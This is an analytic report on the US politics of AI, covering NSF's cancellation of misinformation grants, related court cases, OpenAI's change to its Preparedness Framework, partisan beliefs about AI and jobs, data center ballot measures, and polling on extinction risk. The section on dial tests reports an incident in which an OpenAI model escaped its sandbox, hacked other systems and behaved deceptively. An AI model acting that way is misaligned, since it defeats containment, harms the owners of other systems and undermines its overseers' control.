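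NSF cancelled roughly 400 grants that day. A week later, DOGE announced that NSF had cancelled another 701 (NTD's *DOGE Says US National Science Foundation Canceling Over $325 Million*). On May 2, NSF told NPR that it had ended 344 more (Michigan Public, 2025). By May 21, the agency's list had 1,752 grants, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*.

NSF told the researchers in form letters that their projects no longer matched its priorities. It refused to consider appeals, reasoning that there was nothing to dispute because it had not accused anyone of breaking the rules.

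The administration's larger target was DEI, and most of the cancelled grants had nothing to do with misinformation. Almost half of the grants on NSF's list came from its education directorate. Slightly more than half of the cancelled grants were on a list that Republican senator Ted Cruz released in October 2024, according to Education Week (2025). Cruz had named 3,483 grants that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist perspectives".

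Bainbridge searched NSF's database of grant summaries and found 68 cancelled grants that mentioned misinformation or disinformation, about 4% of the agency's list. Most of the other grants he found on the subject had already ended. In April, Indicator had confirmed 25 terminations, with about $7.5 million still unspent, and guessed that the full loss would be around $30 million. If Bainbridge's count is right and those 25 grants were typical, the loss was closer to $20 million.

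Counting words is a crude method, but NSF seems to have used it too. Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for finding ways around internet censorship in countries such as China and Iran. In IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, Wustrow wonders whether officials searched for certain words and ignored the context. NSF denied having a list of words for applicants to avoid, but it later emerged in court that the agency had picked out grants using "keyword searches and analytics".

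### Why the totals disagree

Published figures for the cost of the terminations range from $233 million to $1.4 billion. Some cover only the first day, while others count different amounts, such as the full value of each grant or only the money NSF had not yet paid.

The most detailed independent records come from Grant Witness, a volunteer project that compiles reports from researchers, court filings and federal spending data. Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (2025) gives the project's totals for August 2025. Later figures are in Grant Witness's *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026) and Scott's *NSF grant data update* (2026).

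| Date | Who counted | Terminated grants | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 18, 2025 | DOGE | 402 | $233 million | "Savings", with no method given |
| April 18, 2025 | Spreadsheet obtained by Nextgov/FCW | about 430 | $328 million | Value of the grants |
| May 21, 2025 | NSF, from COSSA | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | Value of the grants |
| August 29, 2025 | Grant Witness, from Physics Today | 1,552 | $860 million | Money not yet paid |
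| March 23, 2026 | Grant Witness | not given | $693 million | Money not yet paid |
| June 16, 2026 | Grant Witness, from Scott | not given | $762 million | Money unpaid when NSF first cut the grant |

If NSF cancels a $1 million grant after paying out $600,000, the grant adds $1 million to a total based on full value but only $400,000 to one based on unpaid money. This difference in counting explains much of the gap between NSF's total of $1.4 billion and Grant Witness's $860 million.

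Grant Witness's count also leaves out grants that may have been reinstated. Its August figure of 1,552 is lower than NSF's May figure because it had moved 417 other grants into a "possibly reinstated" category. The two groups add up to 1,969 grants that NSF had cancelled at some point.

In 2026, Grant Witness stopped subtracting payments made after a grant was first cut from the recorded loss, so the rise from $693 million to $762 million that year does not mean there was another large wave of cancellations. The June figure is therefore the better estimate of what researchers with cancelled grants stood to lose.

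DOGE's figures are the hardest to reconcile. In two April posts, it claimed savings of $233 million and $203 million, which add up to $436 million, but in the second post it gave the total as "over $325M". DOGE also did not say how much of the money NSF had already spent.

### Grants on AI and fabricated media

It is unclear how many of the cancelled grants concerned AI, because NSF's list does not classify them by subject. An early breakdown in Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* covers 1,043 cancelled grants, of which 85, worth about $45 million, came from the computing directorate. That is only a rough guide, because many computing grants have nothing to do with AI, some AI projects belonged to other directorates, and many of the computing grants were probably cut over DEI. Tarar, Zhou and Elzamzami (2025), in *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, classed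 57% of the cancelled computing grants as focused on DEI.

At least three of the cancelled projects dealt with fabricated or unreliable content:

- A team at the Rochester Institute of Technology was designing a tool to detect photos and videos made by AI.
- Shweta Jain was working on a way to prove where an image or video came from.
- Shiri Dori-Hacohen was using AI to find false or biased health information that does particular harm to minority groups, so the project touched on fairness as well as misinformation.

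A fourth cancelled grant supported Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, in developing ways to teach the public about AI, which was also a priority of Trump's own education department. In *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025), Fiesler calls it the grant "that I thought was totally safe" and suspects it was cut because its summary contained the word "misinformation".

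NSF named AI as one of the administration's priorities, and in July 2025 announced $100 million for five AI research institutes. But the administration removed work on labelling AI-made content from some federal research agreements. NSF singled out a topic that Republicans in Congress had attacked, after their party took the White House, and kept funding other AI research, which is good evidence of partisan influence.

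The direct loss to alignment research was probably small. These four projects either studied people who use AI to mislead others or aimed to help the public understand the technology. Alignment researchers are more concerned with AI systems that deceive their own users or developers, and companies pay for much of that work.

### The courts and the grants that returned

In June 2025, six researchers at the University of California sued the Trump administration on behalf of colleagues across the university. Judge Rita Lin ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore their grants while the case continued. NSF had reinstated 114 awards by the end of the month.

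The order protected researchers whose grants the agencies had ended by form letter without a specific explanation, as well as those who had lost grants because of Trump's orders against DEI. In August, the Supreme Court ruled in a similar case about health research that district courts probably could not order the government to keep paying grants. The appeals court then paused the protection for the form-letter group in December (Bloomberg Government's *9th Cir. Narrows Injunction Over UC Grants* (2025)).

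On May 26, 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges ruled on both groups in *Thakur v. Trump* and lifted the injunction for the form-letter group. They reasoned that a demand for money owed under a grant is essentially a contract claim, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but generally cannot order the government to reinstate a grant.

The judges kept the injunction for the DEI group on First Amendment grounds. The government can decide which programmes to fund and can close those it no longer wants. But it probably cannot cancel individual grants within an existing programme because it dislikes the views they express. The judges treated DEI as a viewpoint, since the term implies that excluding disadvantaged groups is wrong.

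The ruling offers little immediate help to misinformation researchers. Trump's order on free speech is not among the eight executive orders the court lists as the alleged cause of the cuts. A California researcher who lost a grant only because it concerned misinformation therefore seems to belong to the form-letter group, which lost. Researchers at other universities, such as the team in Rochester, were never part of the case.

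The First Amendment argument might still work for the misinformation researchers in a new lawsuit. NSF refused to fund research "with the goal of combating" misinformation, which looks like an objection to the research's purpose and not just its subject. The government could answer that misinformation is a neutral topic whose study it no longer funds. The Ninth Circuit did not settle that question, and its DEI ruling decided only who was likely to win.

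*New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley in April 2026, including two that the California case had restored. NSF alleged that the recipients had not properly disclosed foreign funding, but the researchers denied having any. NSF had not updated its public list of terminations since June 2025, so there was no official record of how many misinformation grants had been restored.

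### OpenAI's decision on persuasion

Three days before NSF's first cancellations, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers it tracks in new models. Its Preparedness Framework lists the abilities it tests for before releasing a model and the safeguards it requires. The first version, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in each area and said it would not release one that still scored above medium after safeguards. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o as medium on persuasion, mainly because the model's written arguments could sometimes be as convincing as a person's.

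The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet its new criteria for a tracked risk. Among other things, the harm had to be sudden or irreversible, and it had to be severe, which the company defined as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of covert influence campaigns.

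These are reasonable grounds for the decision, since propaganda usually works slowly and its effects are hard to measure. But under the new definition, an AI system helping to swing an election might not count as a severe harm, even though many people would consider it a disaster. Rules against campaigning can stop a customer from misusing a model, but unlike a test before release, they don't measure how persuasive the model is.

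There is no direct evidence that politics influenced the change. OpenAI published it before NSF's announcement, though well after Trump's order on free speech. The company also had a commercial reason to drop the category, because the old rules could have prevented it from releasing a future model that scored high on persuasion. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities its safety framework covers, even though it was under the same administration and also had government contracts to protect.

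## Job loss and data centers

Voters in both parties worry about misinformation, but Republican leaders turned against research on it. Job loss and data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, have produced some unusual agreement among politicians as well as voters. Fortune (2025) wrote that Steve Bannon, who helped build Donald Trump's populist movement, had "all but declared war on AI". OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed won a Democratic primary in August 2026 after linking data centers to the power of money in politics.

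### Four sets of beliefs about AI and work

Sophie Borwein and four fellow political scientists think this agreement is fragile. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, published in Public Opinion Quarterly in 2026 under a slightly longer title, they surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians about whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how it would affect wages and hiring. The questions also covered consumer prices and product quality, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026).

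The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding hidden groups in people's answers. They assumed that the public consists of a few groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and estimated the group sizes and probabilities that best reproduced the real answers.

Suppose two groups of equal size are asked whether AI will replace workers and whether it will lower wages. People in group A say yes to each question 90% of the time, and people in group B 20% of the time. The chance that someone who says yes to both questions belongs to group A is 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.2²), or about 95%. For someone who says yes to only one, the chance is 36%, so the method classifies people with mixed views much less reliably. It can also divide people into groups when their opinions vary smoothly.

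Borwein and her colleagues found four groups: "Substituters", who expect AI to replace workers; "Complementers", who expect it to make workers more capable; "Skeptics"; and "Uncertains". *Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes Skeptics as doubtful of AI's promised effects, whereas the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views.

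Substituters tend to support taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers prefer to help people adapt through retraining or wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. The study concludes that these beliefs already divide voters along party lines. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) reported that Substituters were the larger of the two main groups and leaned Republican, while Complementers leaned Democratic, but it called the partisan divides "not yet entrenched".

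Those divides seem to have reversed since the team ran its survey in November 2023, under a Democratic president. In Annenberg's 2026 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm jobs. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but the partisan gap in general concern about AI also reversed, and both changes may reflect who is in power. Borwein and her colleagues may be right that politicians can easily exploit beliefs about AI and jobs, and politicians in either party could do so.

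Substituters also like both limits on immigration, which appeal mainly to the right, and taxes on automation, which appeal mainly to the left. Magistro and colleagues worried that Republican leaders might promote robots as a replacement for immigrant workers, as the Parti Québécois had done. Those leaders would be asking anti-immigration voters to welcome the automation they now fear.

Fear of losing work can also be associated with left-wing views. *What is Work For?* (2026) found that older British workers who valued community and feared that AI would replace them were more supportive of redistribution. The difference was small (0.18 standard deviations), and the study can't show that the fear caused their support.

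### The Institute for Family Studies survey

Concern about jobs does not seem close to splitting the parties. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, similar shares of both parties gave high priority to policies that protect workers. A survey from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, supports the same conclusion.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with extra respondents in five Republican states and Michigan. Respondents were shown statements about AI from five well-known people, in random order and without the speakers' names.

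| Speaker | Gist of the statement | Agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US should cut red tape so its AI companies win | 35% |
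| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

The ranking partly reflects how the statements were worded. Few people would object to moral judgment, whereas Andreessen's statement called AI possibly the best thing civilization has ever created, and 31% disagreed with it. Hawley's result is more informative because his statement was also extreme. The survey hid the speakers' names, so it measured the appeal of each message without elite cues. Some Democrats who agreed with Hawley's words might have rejected them if they had known he said them.

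76% of voters wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Toscano and Stone report strong support for regulating AI among people aligned with either party. Voters seem to object less to reporting requirements than Jacobson and colleagues expected legislators to, at least when the cost isn't mentioned.

The institute was not neutral, since it had already campaigned against preemption, meaning a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone defend their questions by noting that several respondents complained of a bias towards the AI industry. A few comments don't prove the survey was fair, but AP-NORC got a similar result, so the institute's outlook probably doesn't explain the agreement.

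Although voters agreed on policy, only 27% were fairly or very worried that AI would take their own jobs within two years. While 2% said it already had, 47% were not worried at all. College graduates were less worried than other voters.

In an experiment on salience, the survey gave each person a candidate for Congress with a random party and position on AI, and asked whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for preemption hurt Republican candidates among Trump voters in the most Republican states but helped them among Trump voters in Democratic states. Support for faster permits for power plants serving data centers made Democrats less likely to back a candidate and divided Republicans. Toscano and Stone judged that this was not yet a national issue for Republican voters. People often predict their own votes badly, and the argument over data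 centers intensified in the ten months between the survey and the election.

### Why data centers unite their opponents

People with very different politics can oppose the same data center. Farmers may fear for their water and environmentalists for the climate, but both can ask a town council to refuse the permit. They don't have to agree on whether AI is dangerous, or even whether the government should regulate it.

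In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged permits to drill wells for a data center complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building. Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, reports that local farmers and ranchers share the group's concern about water. A lawyer from a family of pecan farmers, who shares that concern, was running for county office as a Republican.

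Others object to data centers because of utility bills, pollution and tax breaks. An organiser in northern Florida said people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers when he knocked on their doors (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). In Memphis, Tennessee, Black-led groups campaigned against pollution from a data center owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which they saw as part of a long history of industry burdening Black neighbourhoods. Another organiser said some people in rural Texas resented tax breaks for data centers while schools were closing (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

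Job loss adds to these complaints, since a data center employs many people during construction but few afterwards, and the software it runs may replace workers elsewhere. But the building trades unions are growing quickly because of the boom, and Levy notes that their members often defend projects at council meetings. Organised labour is therefore divided between workers who build data centers and workers who fear being replaced by AI.

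The dispute over data centers has reached Republican areas because construction has moved there. Before ChatGPT's release, 56% of data center capacity was in states that Kamala Harris later won by at least five points. Now 60% of the capacity under construction is in states that Trump won by at least that much, according to *Data Center Development Is Booming in States That Voted For Trump* (Thomas, 2026). In Osage County, Oklahoma, which Trump won by 41 points, a volunteer fire department turned down $250,000 from Google, according to *Republicans must reject Big Tech land grabs or start losing elections*, a column in The Blaze.

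Trump has consistently defended data centers, but many Republican voters have not followed his lead. *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (Heatmap News, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 2,500 registered voters on how much money they would want in exchange for a data center near their home. A majority said no amount would be enough. Among those who named a price, the median was around $10,000.

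Republican candidates gave voters the opposite cue from Trump's. In August, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described Republicans in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin attacking their Democratic opponents as too friendly to developers. But in Texas, the Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, attacked the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Abbott had once called the state "the epicenter of AI development" but was by then trying to restrict data centers in rural areas.

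### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, voters in ten states opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio, which already had 125 local moratoriums (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), held 21 of the votes. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects.

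The measures varied. In Ohio, Piqua approved an outright ban on data centers, while Defiance banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Some Illinois questions were advisory, and a Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Piqua also removed its mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a data center for Meta.

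Across the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centers. Citizens proposed more than half of the measures, so the votes happened mostly where opponents had already organised. That could have exaggerated the result, but probably not by much, because 76% of voters in an NBC News exit poll said they would oppose a data center in their community.

At least 25 of the measures were in states that Trump won in 2024, and at least nine were in states Harris won. A state's result is weak evidence about any one town, but several of the Ohio towns, including Piqua, Wilmington and Upper Sandusky, are in counties that Trump won by wide margins. In Wilmington, roughly 80% of voters voted against rezoning land for data centers, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). If 70% of a town's voters are Republicans and 80% of its voters oppose a data center, at least five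 in seven of the Republicans voted against it.

Republican candidates may also have lost votes because of data centers. Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, compared 1,540 counties in 16 states and found that strongly Republican counties with large data centers moved 2.2 points further towards the Democrats than similar counties without them. *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* (Scott, 2026) reports a smaller shift of 0.75 points after adjusting for other differences. Republican vote totals fell while Democratic totals barely moved, which suggests that some Republicans didn't vote, though county figures can't prove it. Humans First had just finished a bus tour against data centers, so it had an interest in finding an effect.

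Partisan sorting could still happen. In Annenberg's summer survey, Democrats were already more opposed to local data centers than Republicans were. In November, Democrats who had campaigned against the construction boom won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent "the face of data centers". If voters come to see opposition to data centers as a Democratic cause while Trump keeps defending the industry, the issue would have two of the conditions that preceded sorting on climate change.

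### Who pays for research on AI and jobs

Political agreement about jobs has produced little alignment research, but it has helped create an audience for research by economists and political scientists. Charities, governments and AI companies all support this research.

The Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, gave Magistro $65,241 to track beliefs about AI and work. The project will survey 2,000 people in each of four rounds over 18 months and test whether opinion changes differently by party. That would help show whether the partisan divide over jobs is lasting, which the 2023 survey could not do. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration proposed a research hub on AI and workers at the Department of Labor, so the subject is acceptable to at least some Republican officials.

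AI companies also study how AI could affect work. Since February 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index has used conversations with its model Claude to estimate which kinds of work people do with AI, and the company's Economic Futures Program gives grants to outside researchers. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, compares AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. The companies have data that outsiders lack, but they have a stake in the findings, since evidence of large job losses would strengthen the case for taxing automation.

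Surveys measure what people believe, usage data shows what they do with a model, and GDPval measures how capable a model is. None of this is alignment research in the usual sense. Anthropic's software for summarising conversations without exposing individual users also helps the company find misuse, but an economist who uses the results to study employment is not trying to make Claude follow its instructions better.

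The most likely reason is that AI can cause job loss without any technical failure. Suppose a company buys an AI system to do its bookkeeping. The system makes no mistakes, conceals nothing and does exactly what the company asks, so the company lays off its bookkeepers. An alignment researcher would find nothing to fix. Better alignment could even speed up the layoffs, because a reliable system can more easily replace a person.

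This also explains why bias attracted technical work and job loss did not. A researcher can test for bias with paired prompts, such as two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and try to train away any difference in the model's responses. Whether a model will put someone out of work depends on wages, demand and employers' decisions, so it can't be determined from any single answer the model gives. The obvious remedies are therefore taxes, retraining and labour law.

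Developers can choose whether to build a system that helps bookkeepers or one that replaces them, and they could test how well people work with each. Some alignment researchers worry that people would gradually lose influence over society if AI did most of the work, even if every system behaved as its owner intended. On that view, job loss is part of the problem of keeping humans in control. Concern about jobs is bipartisan, but neither idea has yet led to a standard test for it that developers run before releasing a model.

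Opposition to data centers could affect alignment research more directly, by limiting the computing power available for it. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. One Texas site under construction would mostly serve Anthropic, which sells AI models and does alignment research. A shortage of computing power would slow both, and a company short of capacity might put paying customers ahead of research.

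## Loss of control and human extinction

Partisan sorting on loss of control could affect alignment research more than sorting on jobs or data centers. An AI system that escapes its owner's control is by definition an alignment failure, while one that puts people out of work may be doing exactly what its owner asks. Much alignment research is about systems that deceive people, resist correction or exceed their instructions. Loss of control is also the concern with the clearest recent evidence of sorting.

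YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The liberal share went from 3 points below the conservative share to 17 points above it, and 19 points of that 20-point change came from increased concern among liberals.

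Conservatives' views stayed the same, so opinion did not move toward opposite extremes. The change resembles the one in climate opinion between 2004 and 2008, which also came from Democrats changing their views.

### Testing the 20-point change

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 20-point change in the gap between liberals and conservatives. If each poll included about 350 of each, roughly the number of Democrats and Republicans in YouGov's usual samples of 1,100, chance could shift the gap by up to about 14 points. The true change may still be smaller than 20 points. YouGov also breaks answers down by age, race, income and region, and the most striking difference tends to become the headline.

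The question's wording has hardly changed since 2023. YouGov first asked it that April, right after questions about AI overtaking human intelligence and about an open letter that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics thought these earlier questions might have frightened people, so YouGov ran a second poll without them. The second poll also asked about eight other causes of extinction, and put the question about AI only to people who thought AI could possibly end humanity. YouGov reported that 46% were concerned in both polls.

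Naming a cause seemed to raise concern. Only 43% of people in the second poll were concerned about humanity ending for any reason, although anyone who fears extinction by AI should logically fear extinction in general.

Concern among all adults also dipped between 2023 and 2026, which a comparison of those two years doesn't show. It fell to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, and was back at 43% by June 2025 in a YouGov (2025) poll. Two other polls, from YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026), break down the answers by party but not by ideology.

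| Poll | Groups compared | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Liberals and conservatives | 42% | 45% | −3 |
| March 2025 | Democrats and Republicans | 38% | 35% | +3 |
| March–April 2026 | Democrats and Republicans | 52% | 48% | +4 |
| September 2026 | Liberals and conservatives | 61% | 44% | +17 |

Between the two middle polls, concern about extinction rose by 14 points among Democrats and 13 among Republicans. The share of Republicans who were "not at all concerned" fell from 29% to 17%. Concern therefore grew at about the same pace in both parties for more than a year after Donald Trump returned to office.

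The split may have happened in the five months after April 2026, but part of the jump from 4 to 17 points probably comes from comparing parties in April and ideological groups in September. Both parties contain moderates, which narrows the gap between them. Suppose that in September half of moderates were concerned, that Democrats were 60% liberal and 40% moderate, and that Republicans were 75% conservative and 25% moderate. About 57% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans would then be concerned, a gap of 11 points. In polls of this size, chance alone could turn a gap of 4 points into one of 11. Sorting since 2023 is likely, but its timing is unclear, and the gap between the parties is probably smaller than 17 points.

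YouGov (2025) got the opposite result in August 2025 with a different question, which asked people to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Among Democrats, 12% chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans. Democrats probably chose AI less often because many were more concerned about climate change, which 56% of them chose, compared with 12% of Republicans. Liberals can become much more worried about AI without ranking it above the dangers they already feared.

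### Who can persuade whom

In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, held in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. The script began with problems people already knew about, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved to catastrophe and finally to proposals for regulation.

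The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious then used this story in place of the executives. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. It made catastrophic risk more believable to both conservatives and liberals.

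The executives' failure with conservatives weakens the hope that company leaders could reach Republicans whom other messengers could not. An actual incident seems to work better, but Engagious changed other parts of the script too. It added an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanizing. The firm was also looking for a message that would build support for regulation, and the findings come from focus groups, not a representative sample.

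### Why liberals became more worried

Liberals may be reacting to an administration they see as allied with the AI industry. In early 2026, 50% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats trusted the US government to use technology responsibly, according to YouGov. Liberals who expect officials to let AI companies do as they please have a reason to expect worse outcomes from the same technology.

However, the timing fits this explanation poorly. In the spring of 2026, 14 months into Trump's second term, 52% of Kamala Harris voters and 47% of Trump voters were concerned about extinction, a small difference. If having their own president in office reassured Republicans, as it seems to have done for AI in general, their concern about extinction should have fallen, but it rose. The explanation works only if liberals came to associate AI with Trump mainly during the summer.

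Incidents and warnings from inside the companies match the timing better. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its September poll as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". The dial tests suggest that incidents persuade both sides while warnings from executives persuade mainly liberals, so a rise among liberals alone looks more like the effect of the warnings. The Hugging Face incident probably contributed little by itself, since most people in the August focus groups had not heard of it.

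But executives have been giving such warnings for years. The heads of three leading companies signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, and public concern then fell for about 18 months. If their warnings mattered in 2026, something must have made liberals more willing to believe them.

That something could be a general rise in liberal pessimism about technology, since people who come to dislike a technology may find it easier to believe the worst about it. In the same early 2026 survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end humanity. That nine-point gap was wider than the gap on AI a month later. Democrats had also become more pessimistic about AI overall. The party gap on whether AI's effects on society will be negative grew from 2 points in March 2025 to 10 in the spring of 2026, while the gap on extinction hardly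 changed.

The left is not always more pessimistic about technology, though. Republicans were more worried about its effect on moral values, by 75% to 63%. YouGov asked about extinction by any technology only once in this period, so the answers can't show that liberals had become more pessimistic.

The most likely explanation is that liberals were already becoming more negative about AI, partly because of who was promoting it, and that the warnings of 2026 then gave them something specific to fear. Polling in another country would help test this. British liberals hear the same executives but live under a different government, so if their fear of extinction rose just as much, Trump would be a less likely cause.

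### Agreement on precautions

The parties are much closer on what to do about loss of control than you would expect from the extinction figures. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) gives the results by party.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
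|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | +5 |
| Congress should address loss of control | 87% | 82% | +5 |
| Do not build systems until people can control them | 84% | 83% | +1 |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The institute's aims are a reason for caution. Its announcement of an earlier poll, *New Polling* (2026), includes the statement that voters "want lawmakers to act". In one question of its June poll, the institute told respondents that the federal government was already working with companies to test models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and bioweapons (AI Policy Institute, 2026). Republicans who heard that description would be approving something their own administration was doing.

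Friendly wording would raise support in both parties, however, so it casts more doubt on the high percentages than on the small gaps between the parties. Quinnipiac, which has no such agenda, also found very broad support, with 86% of adults wanting companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. If a third of adults are Republicans, a majority of Republicans would have agreed even if the remaining 14% were all Republicans.

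In the first round of dial tests, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk. The policies included a "kill switch", testing by the Department of Energy, mandatory incident reporting and tighter export controls on AI chips. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted the bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

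### What people would give up

Agreement weakens when a question mentions falling behind other countries. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that they were split on whether to slow down and risk losing ground to reduce that danger. Trump's voters in particular prioritized staying ahead of countries such as China.

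Quinnipiac's question also mentioned a drawback, slower development, and 86% accepted it. The results probably differ because "slower" sounds like an inconvenience to companies, while "behind" raises the possibility that a rival gets there first. The two polls also proposed different things, since safety standards need not slow development much.

Worry about China can lead people to oppose a slowdown for two different reasons. Some may agree that slowing down would make everyone safer but think American leadership matters more. Others may think it would not make anyone safer, because China would carry on and build the same dangerous systems.

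Suppose two voters both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. One believes an American pause would cut it to 5%. The other believes China would ignore the pause, leaving the chance at 10%. They would give YouGov the same answer about extinction but vote for opposite policies, even if they valued American leadership equally. An international agreement could persuade the second voter but would be less persuasive to someone who simply wants America to win. In the dial tests, some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

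The parties can therefore sort on whether the risk exists, on what to give up to reduce it, or on both. YouGov's extinction figures are evidence of sorting on whether the risk exists. The evidence of sorting on what to give up is weaker in one respect, because Politico's poll shows a difference at one time rather than a change. But the disagreement over what to give up is easier to see, and it is consistent with the 20-point gap Pew found on the importance of leading the world in AI.

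An early poll suggests that the disagreement depends on the policy. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults that April and found that support for regulating AI varied by party, but support for pausing some AI research did not. A temporary pause may have sounded less like big government than a permanent regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. Rivalry with China has since given Republicans a separate reason to reject a pause.

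Partisan sorting over whether loss of control is a real danger would affect research differently from sorting over how much to give up to prevent it. If Republicans came to believe the danger was imaginary, their appointees could cancel work on it as a waste of money. If they accepted the danger but refused to slow down, research would be one of the few responses left to them, because developing a better method for detecting deception does not require anyone to stop building AI. The second kind of sorting could even make alignment research more attractive to politicians who oppose a pause.

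Few voters are likely to demand action on the risk of extinction from AI. In a poll by The Argument, a political magazine, in May and June 2026, about a quarter of respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results for the magazine, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters.

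### The left's distraction argument

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the left. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary powerful machines and ignored harms that companies were already causing, including the exploitation of workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms.

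The first part of the argument is that regulators, journalists and funders have limited attention, so time spent on extinction leaves less for discrimination and labour conditions. The second is that the companies benefit from the focus on extinction, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive and rules about a hypothetical future cost them nothing today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first part in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI causing a catastrophe. Those participants became more worried about catastrophic risk but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned people more than catastrophic risk did.

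This is good evidence that ordinary people can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about organisations with fixed budgets, because a foundation that gives $10 million to research on deception cannot also give that money to research on discrimination. The distraction argument is therefore stronger for grants and committee time than for public opinion. But researchers who study deception could make the same complaint about research on discrimination, and neither group is automatically entitled to the money.

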